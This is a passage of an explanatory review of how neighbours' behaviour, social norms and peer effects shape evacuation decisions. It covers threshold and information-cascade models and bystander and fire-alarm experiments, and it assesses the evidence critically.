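# Social cues and descriptive norms as triggers of evacuation and preparedness

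## How other people's behaviour can trigger protective action

When officials warn of a hurricane, flood or wildfire, many people look at what those around them are doing before they decide whether to leave. Suppose a couple with two children live three streets from a beach in Texas. At noon they get a phone alert ordering them to evacuate before a hurricane forecast for that night. The sky is as grey as it was yesterday. One neighbour is carrying suitcases to her car, but another is mowing his lawn. The couple ring a sister who lives nearer the water, turn on the television and keep watching the street. By three o'clock four cars have left, and the couple start to pack.

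Researchers use the word "milling" for the time people spend ringing round and looking out of the window before they act on a warning. According to an article on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, the sociologists Turner and Killian used it for a loosely organised activity that follows norms the group works out as it goes, and Dennis Mileti later used it for how people seek and share information about a warning. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of American research on public alerts, describes milling as something people do whatever the hazard, the alert technology or the sender. While they mill, people work out what the message means, whether they believe it and whether it applies to them. People also delay for reasons unrelated to their neighbours' behaviour. They need time to pack, and families wait until everyone is together,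 including children still at school.

Checking a warning is often sensible. Lindell and Perry (2012) point out in *The Protective Action Decision Model* that people who confirm a warning may be more likely to comply with it in the end. But checking takes time, and if the message is vague, people can keep asking until it is too late to get out. Better messages seem to help a little. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) compared mobile alerts of different lengths and found that longer ones reduced people's inclination to search for confirmation, although the study measured only what respondents said they intended to do.

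### Cues, norms and peer effects

A protective action is anything people do to reduce harm from a threat, such as driving inland, storing water or buying flood insurance. Besides the warning itself, two kinds of cue can prompt people to act. An environmental cue is a physical sign of the threat, such as smoke over a ridge. A social cue is something other people do, within sight or earshot, that bears on whether the threat is real, such as a neighbour packing suitcases.

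Hazards differ in the environmental cues they produce. Lindell and Perry contrast the unmistakable funnel and roar of a tornado with the sea drawing back before a tsunami, which people easily misread. Ionising radiation and some toxic chemicals produce no cue at all. Yet many people want physical signs before they act. Carol Freeman, who worked on a review of evacuation research at Argonne National Laboratory, told Scientific American that people would like to see the fire coming over the ridge first. Without such signs, a household has to rely largely on the warning and other people.

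Definitions of a social cue differ on whether it includes behaviour that discourages action. The National Academies count only signs that reinforce the presence of the hazard and the need to act, such as seeing or hearing that others are taking the recommended action. Lindell and Perry include any observation of what others do. Their definition covers a man mowing his lawn during an evacuation, and it would be odd to exclude him, since seeing him may be why someone else on the street is still at home.

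Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated two meanings of "norm" that earlier work had treated as one. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, or what a member believes they do. If eight of the ten households on a street have left by evening, leaving is the descriptive norm there. An injunctive norm is what most people approve of, or seem to. If most neighbours would think badly of parents who kept their children in a flood zone, there is an injunctive norm in favour of leaving. The two are easy to confuse because people usually do what they approve of, but they can conflict, as when everybody on a street thinks families ought to obey an evacuation order and nobody has left yet.

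A peer effect is a change in one actor's behaviour caused by the behaviour of a peer, meaning an actor of the same kind, such as another household for a household or another firm for a firm. The neighbour's packing had a peer effect on the couple if they would have stayed at home had she not brought her suitcases outside. If they would have left by three o'clock because of the evacuation order alone, her packing had no peer effect on them, even if they left right after she did.

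### Four ways of influence

*Social interactions in health behaviors and conditions* uses economists' terms to sort peer effects by whether the group changes an individual's preferences, beliefs or constraints. Evacuation needs a slightly finer division, because seeing others leave can affect the couple in four ways, and these lead to different results when the others stay.

The most obvious way other people's behaviour can trigger protective action is by providing evidence of danger. A neighbour who leaves may have heard a later forecast or lived through the last hurricane. Mileti and Peek (2000) list the behaviour of people nearby among the things a person uses to form a "definition of the situation", a working idea of what is going on, before acting deliberately. If a household treats its neighbours' behaviour as evidence, it should matter a great deal who is leaving. A neighbour who works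 for the coastguard should count for more than three who know only what the household knows. Similarly, a street full of parked cars is evidence of safety, but weak evidence. Some people stay because they have judged the risk small, but others stay because they missed the alert, have no car or are waiting for a child, and someone looking out of a window can't tell which.

People who evacuate early risk looking foolish to their neighbours if the storm turns out to sea. *Social interactions in health behaviors and conditions* mentions fear of social sanctions as one reason people keep to what their group does, and this applies to evacuation too. Once several households have left, leaving no longer stands out. While everyone stays, fear of embarrassment keeps people at home even if they are privately alarmed. Neighbours are reassured by seeing each other stay, so a street can look calm although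 few people on it feel calm (psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance). A household moved mainly by embarrassment should respond to others much less when nobody can see what it does, for instance after dark. If it instead treats its neighbours' departures as evidence of danger, they should still influence it after dark, provided it can tell who has left.

Other people's behaviour can also teach people what to do. People cannot take an action that has not occurred to them or that they do not know how to carry out. Lindell and Perry give the example of neighbours packing their cars before a hurricane, which shows others what can be done. The strongest support for this concerns preparation in ordinary times. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*, analysed a survey of 2,772 respondents, weighted to represent the continental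 United States. They theorised that seeing others prepare increases people's knowledge of what to do, their belief that it works, and how much they talk about it and search for information, and that all of these lead to preparing. They concluded that seeing what others had done and receiving recommendations played key but different parts in getting people to prepare. The survey could not establish the order of events, so the researchers based their sequence on earlier work. A household that is already preparing may well notice more of its neighbours doing so.

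Neighbours who stay also show other households how to stay, including which windows to board and how much water to run into the bath. This effect should be largest for unfamiliar actions and weaker for households that already know what to do, such as a family that has evacuated twice before.

Last, other people's choices change what the couple stand to gain or lose. A neighbour who is driving inland may offer a lift. An emptying street means closed shops and nobody to help if the water comes up, so staying gets worse as others go. Leaving also gets harder, because heavy traffic slows everyone down. Lindell and Perry warn that people who wait until the last minute may still be driving when the storm arrives. *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) describes an example in Texas. Residents of coastal Galveston have to drive inland through Harris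 County, and if Harris County residents leave without needing to (a shadow evacuation), they can block the road for those who do need it.

The payoff can therefore lead people to do the opposite of what others do. A couple who see the whole street leave might hurry to beat the queue, or decide it is too late to leave and they are safer at home than in a stationary car. If the others stay, the clear road makes it easier to go, though having neighbours nearby to help is a reason to stay. Unlike evidence or embarrassment, the payoff doesn't push people in a generally predictable direction, and a study that finds people following their neighbours may be measuring the net effect of pushes in both directions.

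Cialdini and colleagues showed that a descriptive norm can either encourage or discourage a behaviour, though they studied littering, a much smaller matter than a hurricane. They put handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital parking garage with no bins, and watched whether 139 returning visitors took them away or dropped them. In alternating two-hour blocks, they kept the garage clean or strewed it with rubbish. In the littered garage 41 per cent of visitors dropped the handbill, against 11 per cent in the clean one.

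They also had an accomplice walk towards half of the visitors and drop a handbill in front of them, and merely walk past the other half. In the littered garage, 54 per cent of visitors littered after seeing the accomplice do it, against 32 per cent of those the accomplice merely walked past. In the clean garage the figures were 6 and 14 per cent, the reverse of what simple imitation would predict. The researchers' explanation is that the accomplice drew visitors' eyes to the floor, and so to what everybody else had done. The drop from 14 to 6 per cent is too small, with this number of visitors, to rule out chance, and visitors had nothing to lose whether they littered or not. Still, it suggests that in an evacuation, one car pulling out of an otherwise full street may draw attention to how many are still parked.

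### The Protective Action Decision Model

Many evacuation researchers use the Protective Action Decision Model, which Lindell and Perry developed from decades of disaster studies and revised in 2012, to explain how cues, warnings and delay fit together. The model starts with environmental cues, social cues and warnings. People have to encounter, notice and understand these, and from them they form perceptions of the threat, the available actions and the other parties involved, such as officials, employers and other households. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best and whether they must act now. When they cannot answer one of these questions, they look for more information, including by milling, and return to the cues and warnings. Social cues therefore enter the process at the start and each time people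 look for more information, and they also help people work out what they could do. Even people who have firmly decided to act may be unable to because they lack a car or a safe place to go. Lindell and Perry do not claim that everyone goes through every step, since an order from a source with enough authority may make people leave at once, even without an explanation.

The model has had practical influence. According to the International Association of Fire Chiefs' notice *FEMA Released Research Findings to Improve Public Messaging for Evacuations and Sheltering-in-Place* (2021), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used the model to set the five research questions for a review it commissioned of more than 120 peer-reviewed articles on evacuation and sheltering. One question concerned environmental and social cues. The model is less helpful as a guide to how much social cues matter.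 Lindell and Perry wrote in 2012 that disaster research had found conformity to be a significant influence on evacuation, but that no work within their model had directly examined subjective norms, meaning people's sense of what those who matter to them expect.

*Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* (2018) used telephone surveys conducted from 1995 to 2012, each with 400 residents of a community at high risk of a chemical release from petrochemical plants. Perceptions of the protective actions and of stakeholder norms predicted whether residents intended to shelter indoors, but perceptions of the threat did not. This fits the idea that people attend to more than danger. However, the surveys measured what residents said they would do, and officials and companies had had years to teach them one particular response.

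### Did the others' behaviour cause the action?

People tend to evacuate when their neighbours do. Huang pooled the results of earlier hurricane studies and found that seeing peers evacuate was among the strong and consistent predictors of a household's own evacuation. The reason is hard to establish, because neighbours often live at the same elevation and receive the same evacuation order, so they would quite likely leave at about the same time even if they couldn't see each other. In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000), the economist Charles Manski argued that many different processes can produce the same observable outcomes, so data on outcomes alone leave room for many interpretations. He thought that progress would need richer data, including controlled experiments and direct questions about what people want and expect.

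Few evacuation studies have followed people over time. Thompson, Garfin and Silver (2017), in *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, reviewed 83 papers and found only four that did, and only two of those began before the disaster. Nearly all the rest questioned people once, often months afterwards, when those who left and those who stayed may remember their neighbours' behaviour differently.

Other researchers build models in which each simulated household leaves once a certain number or share of others have left. They then work out how far one departure can spread, which shows what influence could do if it exists. Experimenters stage emergencies and control what the other people in the room do. This lets them establish cause, but the danger is brief and often mild. Surveys and telephone location data cover real evacuations, in which neighbours share the risk. The 2011 tsunami in Japan adds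 a case in which people had minutes to decide. In message experiments, researchers randomly choose who learns what other households are doing, though many record only what people say they would do. COVID-19 offers evidence on precautions that lasted for months, and on governments that could watch one another impose lockdowns. Companies and states watching each other's response to warning signs from AI systems are a further case, with far fewer actors to study. In every case, the question is whether others' behaviour caused the action or whether it would have happened anyway.

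## Models of how action spreads from one person to the next

Most models of how evacuation spreads build on an idea that the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed for riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). People in a crowd have different thresholds, meaning the proportion of the group that must act before they do. A person's threshold is the point where the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs. Granovetter thought the idea would also fit strikes, migration and walking out of a dull lecture. Of these, walking out of a lecture is perhaps the most similar to evacuating before a hurricane.

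### Thresholds

Suppose 100 households have thresholds running from 0 to 99. One will leave even if nobody else does, one needs to see a single departure, one needs to see two, and so on up to a household that will leave only after the other 99. The household with threshold 0 leaves first, which prompts the household with threshold 1 to leave. Those two departures prompt the household with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have left.

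If the household with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the household with threshold 0 would still leave, but no other household would leave after seeing only one departure, so the other 99 would stay. The average threshold would rise from 49.5 to 49.51.

Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what the group did. He suggested that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, though the two crowds are almost identical. Similarly, an official who sees a street full of parked cars might conclude that the residents don't take the warning seriously, even though 99 of these 100 households are exactly as willing to leave as their counterparts on the street that emptied.

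The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. If *r(t)* is the share of the group that has acted by step *t*, and *F(x)* is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then *r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*. For example, if 60 per cent have acted by one step, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will have acted by the next. Action stops spreading when *F(r) = r*, which means that everyone whose threshold has been reached has already acted.

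Granovetter used this model to show that a small change in the spread of people's thresholds can cause a large change in how many act. He took 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the standard deviation. When it was small, few people had thresholds near zero and the chain soon stopped. As it increased towards 12.2, the final number acting rose slowly to about six. Just past 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. The average threshold was still 25, but enough people now had low thresholds for the chain to reach those in the middle.

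Chance can have a similar effect. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common in a large city, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 per cent of these crowds will contain nobody who acts unprompted, and in another 14 per cent one person will act and nobody will follow. So two streets whose residents hold the same attitudes and get the same warning could respond quite differently.

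People also pay more attention to some neighbours than to others. In Granovetter's example, a person with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd of 100 where 48 have acted. Among strangers she would hold back, but 20 of the crowd are her friends, 15 of whom have acted, and she gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. The weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so she joins. Friendship doesn't always help action spread. When Granovetter simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in most settings was that only one person acted, because the extra weight given to friends broke the sequence in which each person's action triggers the next.

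### Information cascades

A threshold combines all the reasons others' behaviour matters to a person, whether evidence, embarrassment, learning or payoffs. Economists have looked more closely at evidence alone. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that sensible people who learn from one another's actions can soon enter an "informational cascade", in which each ignores what they privately know and copies the others.

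Suppose a flood has a 50% chance of happening. Each household has a private clue, such as a relative's reading of the forecast, and each clue is right two times in three. Households decide in turn whether to leave, and each sees what the earlier ones did. A household leaves if it thinks a flood is more likely than not, and follows its own clue if it thinks both outcomes are equally likely.

Ana decides first. Her clue indicates danger, so she puts the chance of a flood at 2/3 and leaves. Ben sees her leave and infers her clue. If his own clue indicated safety, the two would cancel out, and he would follow his own clue and stay. He leaves, so his clue must also have indicated danger.

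Carla's clue says "safe". A "danger" clue is twice as likely if a flood is coming as if it isn't (2/3 against 1/3), so each one doubles the odds of a flood, and each "safe" clue halves them. Carla starts at even odds, doubles them for Ana, doubles them again for Ben and halves them for her own clue:

1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2

Odds of two to one are a probability of 2/3. Carla leaves, although her own clue told her she was safe. Dev, who decides next, learns nothing from her departure, because she would have left whatever her clue said. He is in the same position as she was, so he leaves too, and so does everyone after him. (In Bikhchandani and colleagues' own version a torn household tosses a coin. Ben's departure is then weaker evidence and Carla's figure falls to 5/9, but she still leaves.)

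The same arithmetic can lead a whole street to stay. If Ana and Ben both stay, Carla infers that both their clues pointed to safety. Even if her own clue points to danger, the odds of danger are 1 × ½ × ½ × 2 = ½, a probability of 1/3, so she stays. Every later household also stays, even if all their clues point to danger. A hundred households that pooled their clues would almost certainly get the right answer, but here all hundred decisions are based on only the first two clues.

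If a flood really is coming, Ana and Ben both get "danger" clues with probability 4/9 and both get "safe" clues with probability 1/9. If their clues differ, they cancel out and the next two households start afresh. So the street locks into leaving four times in five and into staying one time in five. Copying makes sense for each household, because one that ignored its neighbours would wrongly stay one time in three. But copying also makes households err together. Usually nearly everyone leaves, but one time in five nearly everyone stays, whereas if households ignored one another, about a third would stay in every flood.

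The example assumes that a household leaves only if a flood is more likely than not. Many would leave at a much lower chance, since drowning is far worse than a wasted night in a motel. A lower threshold doesn't remove the problem. If households leave whenever the chance of a flood is above one in four, and that chance is exactly one in four before anyone looks at a clue, the choices of the same two neighbours will still determine what the rest of the street does.

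Cascades break easily, however. Even if a thousand households on a street have stayed, they may be acting on only two clues, so one public announcement about as reliable as a single household's clue can be enough to make the next household go by its own. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that social sanctions and a taste for conforming grow stronger as more people join in, whereas later joiners add no information to a cascade. If a late official message gets residents to leave after hours of staying put, they were probably relying on each other for information and weren't mainly afraid of looking foolish.

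The order in which people decide also matters. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else copies that person and ignores their own information. Suppose Ana goes first, and because she works for the coastguard, her clue is slightly more reliable than the others'. Ben will follow her even if his clue disagrees, so Carla learns nothing from his action. If Ana's clue were slightly less reliable than theirs, Ben would go by his own, and Carla could learn from his action as well as Ana's. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore argue that society may do best if the best-informed people act last, when they can still break a mistaken cascade, though they could not easily see how such an order would come about. For someone who already knows the right answer and wants others to adopt it, they recommend persuading a community's early, well-informed leaders.

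### When people can see only those who leave

Carla could see that Ana and Ben had decided to stay. On a real street she would see only two parked cars, and couldn't tell whether Ana and Ben had decided to stay or were still making up their minds. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck studied this kind of situation in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. Participants in their laboratory experiments decided one after another whether to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each had a private signal that was right 70 per cent of the time and knew how many people had already invested, but not how many had declined.

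In theory, a person with a good signal about a project should invest even when nobody else has. If everyone with a good signal held back after seeing no investments, nobody would ever invest, and the lack of investments would give no information about the project. Cascades of investing can still happen, because a person with a bad signal should invest anyway after seeing two investments in a group of three, four in a group of ten or seven in a group of 19. In the larger groups, a visible minority can therefore be enough to start a cascade.

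The participants behaved differently. In the groups of ten and 19, people who saw that nobody had invested usually didn't invest either, and gave their own signal too little weight. Once enough others had invested to start a cascade, they joined it less often than they should have. Investment occurred no more than 40 per cent of the time in these groups, when it should have occurred almost 60 per cent of the time. If people treat departures from a street in the same way, parked cars reassure them too much and seeing others leave influences them too little. However, the participants were deciding whether to invest in a project for laboratory payments, which is very different from deciding whether to leave home.

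In earlier experiments, participants saw every choice and often relied too heavily on their own signals. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, responded to a 1997 experiment in which Anderson and Holt had reported strong support for cascade theory. Huck and Oechssler found little sign that people did the calculation Carla does. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

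### When one example is not enough

A single phone call can pass on news of a warning, but leaving home is disruptive, and a household may need to see several others go first. Several departures are better evidence of danger, since one neighbour with suitcases could be going on holiday but three on the same afternoon probably aren't. They also give more reassurance to a household that worries about looking foolish. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy call this kind of spread complex contagion, in which one contact is not enough to pass the behaviour on. Modellers often treat social epidemics this way, according to *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation* (2013).

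How departures spread depends on the shape of the network. Suppose 1,000 households live in a ring around a lake, each watches the two nearest houses on each side, and each leaves once it sees two departures. If two next-door households leave, the next one along sees both and leaves too. The household after that then sees two departures, and so on around the lake.

Now suppose each household still has four contacts, but they are scattered at random among the 1,000 households. If two households leave, another will follow only if it is in contact with both. The chance that any such household exists is about 1 per cent, so evacuation almost always stops at the first two.

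If one example is enough, the scattered network has the advantage instead. Starting from a single household, news on the ring reaches four more homes at each step, for a total of 17 households after four steps. On the scattered network it reaches up to four new homes, then 12, 36 and 108, for a total of up to 161. Scattered contacts therefore spread a warning quickly, while clustered contacts, where people's neighbours also watch one another, are better at spreading a demanding action such as leaving.

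Clustering also has drawbacks. Residents of a close-knit street who mainly watch each other can stay put while the rest of the town leaves, because they see few of the departures. They may also count the same evidence more than once. If Ben left only because Ana did, Carla sees two departures but has only one independent piece of evidence that she should leave.

### Models built for evacuation

Hasan and Ukkusuri (2011), in *A threshold model of social contagion process for evacuation decision making*, adapted Duncan Watts's general model of spread through networks to hurricane evacuation. In the model, each household leaves once the share of its relatives, friends and colleagues who have left reaches its threshold. They used computer-generated networks of 2,000 links, each divided into two communities, with four-fifths of the links inside a community in the basic version. Each run started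 with one household leaving, and they ran each setting 100 times.

The modelers assigned each household a threshold at random from a range in which every value was equally likely, rather than measuring thresholds. They justified the number of contacts by its match with a survey of how many people Americans discuss important matters with, but gave no comparable evidence for the thresholds.

A household will respond to a single departure only if one contact is a large enough share of all its contacts. With a threshold of 15 per cent, a household with five contacts needs one of them to leave and a household with ten needs two. Well-connected households are therefore less likely to leave after a single departure, while poorly connected ones have few people to influence. Hasan and Ukkusuri derived the point at which one departure can set off a large evacuation, and their simulations closely matched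 it. When households had very few contacts, the evacuation could fail to reach everyone even if thresholds were very low. Hasan and Ukkusuri suggest that officials may need to do more in communities whose residents know few people.

More links between the two communities made the evacuation spread faster, which seems to contradict the lake example. The reason is probably that households' thresholds were low. In one set of runs, households had six contacts on average and an average threshold of 10 per cent. A single departure is about 17 per cent of a typical household's contacts, which is enough to make most households leave. Evacuation therefore spread like news in these runs, with one contact usually enough to pass it on, and scattered links help that kind of spread. With higher thresholds, links between the communities might have helped much less, so advice to build them depends heavily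 on thresholds that nobody had measured.

Hasan and Ukkusuri also found that leaving spread faster when it started with a randomly chosen household than with the one that had the most contacts. They tentatively suggested that a very well-connected household starts with more contacts than the group it can tip. They acknowledged that warning people at random may not be practical in a real hurricane. In their model, it also makes no difference whether a person who leaves knows anything, so the coastguard officer's departure counts for no more than anyone else's. In the cascade model, the officer's departure matters a great deal and can lead everyone else to disregard their own information. In Granovetter's example, the street with one departure had someone willing to go first but no one willing to go second.

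In a further experiment they let relatives count three times as much as friends and neighbours. Up to an average threshold of about 15 per cent, networks with more family ties had larger evacuations. From this they concluded that warnings sent through social media were unlikely to set off larger evacuations. The support for this conclusion is weak because it depends on a weight of three that they chose themselves. They compared their simulations only with their own equations, not with a real evacuation.

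Threshold models of this kind assume that once enough others have left to make a household want to go, further departures will not make it want to stay. Granovetter noted that some cases need a more complex model, such as a diner who avoids both empty and packed restaurants. Evacuation is another such case if people stay behind to guard their homes from looters. In *Two-Mode Threshold Graph Dynamical Systems for Modeling Evacuation Decision-Making During Disaster Events*, Halim, Kuhlman and colleagues (2020) gave households two thresholds, so that a household may leave once enough of its neighbours have gone but stays to protect its property if too many have. In one illustration, leaving out the fear of looting raised the predicted evacuation rate by as much as 50 per cent. This is a comparison between simulations, so it shows how much the assumption affects the prediction but doesn't measure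 how many people actually stay because of looters.

Other modellers have moved away from counting neighbours. Kooijman's (2025) thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The hurricane is coming, should I stay or should I go?*, simulates Hurricane Irma's approach to Miami-Dade County, Florida, in 2017. It uses an agent-based model, in which each simulated person follows their own rules and responds to changing conditions. The simulated residents go through stages taken from the Protective Action Decision Model, influenced by other people's actions, the weather and the media. They move on to choosing an action when their perceived risk, rather than the number of neighbours who have left, passes a set level. Raising that level increased the number of residents who never made up their minds from about 50 to 330.

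Kooijman built the simulated population from a survey of residents and compared its decision times with those that survey respondents reported for Irma. On average, the simulated residents decided late in the afternoon of 7 September (113 hours after the start of 3 September). This is a closer check than Hasan and Ukkusuri made, but it is not independent, because survey answers went into both the model and the test. It also provides little evidence about the influence of neighbours, because the weather, the news and official warnings all became more alarming as Irma approached, and a model with no social influence might have produced similar times. The simulation made popular destinations more popular than they were in the survey, possibly because its residents copied one another too much.

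### Why thresholds are hard to measure

A modeller who knew every household's threshold in advance could predict how far an evacuation would spread, but Granovetter recognised that thresholds are difficult to measure before people act on them. Thresholds can also change with the situation, so a household's threshold in one hurricane may not predict its threshold in the next. Evacuation surveys rarely help because they don't usually record whom each household knows, which Hasan and Ukkusuri gave as a reason for building a model.

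Thresholds can also be inferred from the order in which people acted, so that a household that was the fifth to leave has a threshold of four. Granovetter conceded that this is circular as an explanation, but thought the results might help to predict what other groups would do. He described a test by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier worked out how women's characteristics related to their thresholds in 18 villages and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did far better than standard methods, and when they explained less, it did worse. Even the good results need caution, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period Dozier was trying to predict.

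Inferring thresholds from the order in which people left also assumes that they were responding to each other. Granovetter quotes Max Weber's example of a street where everyone opens an umbrella when it starts to rain. Some umbrellas go up before others, but most people are responding to the rain. Suppose five households leave a street an hour apart. Judged by that sequence, their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and stopping the first would have kept all five at home. But they could also have left at those times if they had all decided to go as soon as the evacuation order came and some took longer to pack. Then every threshold was 0, and stopping the first would have kept only that household at home.

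## Experiments with smoke, alarms and staged emergencies

Researchers can get round this problem by staging the danger themselves and deciding what the other people present will do.

### The smoke-filled room

The best-known experiment of this kind is by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they invited male students at Columbia University in New York to an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a small waiting room, whitish smoke began to puff through a vent in the wall. The researchers watched through a one-way window to see whether anyone would go out and report it. They ended the test if nobody had done so six minutes after noticing the smoke, by which time it was hard to see in the room.

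In Latané and Darley's experiment, 18 of the 24 students who waited alone reported the smoke, and 12 did so within two minutes of noticing it. Ten others each sat with two actors who looked at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires. Only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes, waved the fumes away and kept writing. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three students with no actors. Somebody reported the smoke in three of these groups, and only one of the 24 students did so in the first four minutes.

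Each group of three had three chances to produce a report, yet the groups reported the smoke far less often than the behaviour of lone students would predict. Each lone student had a 25 per cent chance of not reporting. If students in groups had behaved the same way, all three would have kept quiet only 1.6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and about 98 per cent of groups would have reported the smoke. Only 38 per cent did. Three people acting independently would produce that figure if each had about a 15 per cent chance of reporting, which is close to the one in ten who reported beside the actors. The students therefore seem to have discouraged each other from reporting about as much as people instructed to look calm did. With only eight groups and ten students beside actors, neither figure is precise, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 38 and 98 per cent.

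In interviews afterwards, students who reported the smoke said they hadn't been sure it was a fire but thought it strange enough to check. Those who stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, some thought it was smog meant to imitate city life, and two suggested a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. The results show that this can't be right, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask evacuees whether their neighbours influenced them.

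### Three explanations

Steve Nida's entry in EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three processes that Latané and Darley thought could hold people back. One is social influence, in which people take others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The groups of three students may have experienced pluralistic ignorance, with each student looking calm to the others while privately wondering about the smoke. When a student sat with two actors, the actors had no worries to hide, and their calm misled the student.

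Audience inhibition is the fear of looking foolish in front of others. A student might have suspected a fire and still stayed because he didn't want to seem frightened. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that this explains everything, because someone who quietly walks out looks frightened only to people who have noticed the smoke, and they have the same reason to leave. We can't tell from the interviews whether embarrassment kept students in the room, because a student who had stayed for that reason might well prefer to say he had thought the smoke was steam.

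The third process is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the task to the others. Latané and Darley became interested in it after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when newspapers reported that many witnesses had done nothing. The reports were inaccurate, as *Bystander apathy* explains, but this doesn't affect the experiments. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they had students overhear what sounded like another student having an epileptic seizure. Eighty-five per cent of those who believed that only they could hear the seizure reported it, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed that four others were also listening. The students couldn't see or be seen by the supposed listeners, so calm faces and embarrassment explain little of the difference.

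Diffusion of responsibility should matter less for evacuation than for calling for help, because one student can report smoke for everyone in the room, but each person has to leave individually. People can still rely on others to find out whether there is a fire.

A researcher could separate the three explanations by controlling who sees whom. Diffusion of responsibility requires only that people know others are present. People can be reassured by others' calm only if they see them, and embarrassed only if they think others can see them. In the 1970s the two psychologists tested this by using television cameras and monitors to link people in separate rooms while an experimenter appeared to suffer an electric shock. They reported that people helped less often as more of these processes operated, which suggests that all three matter, although the person in danger was again someone other than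 the participant.

### One companion and a fire alarm

In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) tested whether people would leave a room when a fire alarm went off. They told their 150 participants, whose average age was 21, that the study was about attention and head movements. Each participant stood in front of a screen at Brown University and judged whether pairs of pictures matched. Ten minutes into the task, while the experimenter was out of the room, a fire alarm above the door started to sound and flash.

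A third of the participants were alone. Another third had a companion, played by an actor, who looked at the alarm and walked out in about ten seconds. The remaining third had a companion who glanced at the alarm, carried on with the task, and shrugged if asked what to do. Half of each group were in the real room, and the other half wore a headset that showed a copy of it, with a computer-generated figure as the companion.

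| What the companion did | Participants who left the real room (of 25) | Participants who left the virtual room (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| No companion | 17 | 9 |
| Walked out | 23 | 15 |
| Carried on with the task | 3 | 6 |

In the real room, 17 of the 25 people who were alone left. Three left when a companion stayed, and 23 left when a companion left. A companion who left could add at most eight departures, because only eight of the people who were alone had stayed. If companions only ever moved people towards doing what they did themselves, the one who stayed changed the minds of 14 out of a possible 17 people, and the one who left changed the minds of six out of a possible eight. These proportions are similar, so the results don't show that a companion who stays has much more influence than one who leaves.

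The evidence that a companion's departure gets people to leave is weaker, however. If it made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 17 and 23 would still appear about seven times in 100 by chance. Combining the two rooms gives 26 of 50 against 38 of 50, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Kinateder and Warren also report that the odds of leaving were ninety times higher with a companion who left than with one who stayed, but the share of people leaving was a little under eight times as high, at 92 per cent against 12 per cent. The odds ratio is much larger because odds grow very quickly when nearly everyone does something. It was also calculated from rounded numbers, and without rounding it is about 84.

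Simple threshold models of evacuation do not easily explain these results. Someone alone in the room and someone beside a companion who carries on with the task have both seen nobody leave, so a model based only on departures would treat them alike. Yet 17 of 25 people left when alone, compared with 3 of 25 when beside such a companion. People were evidently responding to the sight of someone staying, as well as to the absence of anyone leaving.

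A companion's departure had a clearer effect on whether people left than on how quickly they left. Among those who left the real room, the average time before they started moving was 26 seconds for people who were alone, 21 seconds for those whose companion had left, and 23 seconds for those whose companion had stayed. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the last average comes from only three people. Kinateder and Warren describe an earlier experiment with a virtual tunnel fire in which passive virtual figures did delay participants' decision to leave.

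### What the companion changed

After the alarm, Kinateder and Warren asked participants to rate how much risk they had felt, from 0 to 100. If a calm companion discourages people from leaving by making the danger seem smaller, people beside one should have given lower ratings. The ratings didn't differ reliably with the companion's behaviour, and they didn't help to predict who left. This counts somewhat against the idea that people took the companion's behaviour as evidence of danger or safety, though the difference was close to statistical significance and a larger study might have found a reliable effect. People may also rate a danger differently once they know it wasn't real.

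Embarrassment or uncertainty about what the experimenter wanted would fit these results better. The participants were being paid to do a task, and they may have taken a companion's continuing to work as a sign that they were expected to do the same.

Results from the virtual room also hint that embarrassment may help keep people from leaving. The researchers told participants that the figure beside them was a recording of the previous participant, so it couldn't see them or think them foolish. A companion who stayed had less effect than in the real room, cutting departures only from 9 to 6. But participants believed that the next person would see a recording of them, so they still had an audience of a kind. They also took the virtual alarm less seriously. In the virtual room 68 per cent thought it was part of the experiment, against 20 per cent in the real one, and people who think an alarm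 is staged have less reason to leave whatever their companion does.

### Why an alarm is often not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in an essay about AI that a fire alarm could solve the problem of the smoke-filled room, since everyone can hear it and knows that the others can too. He thought its main function was to make leaving socially acceptable, because nobody looks panicky for walking out when it rings.

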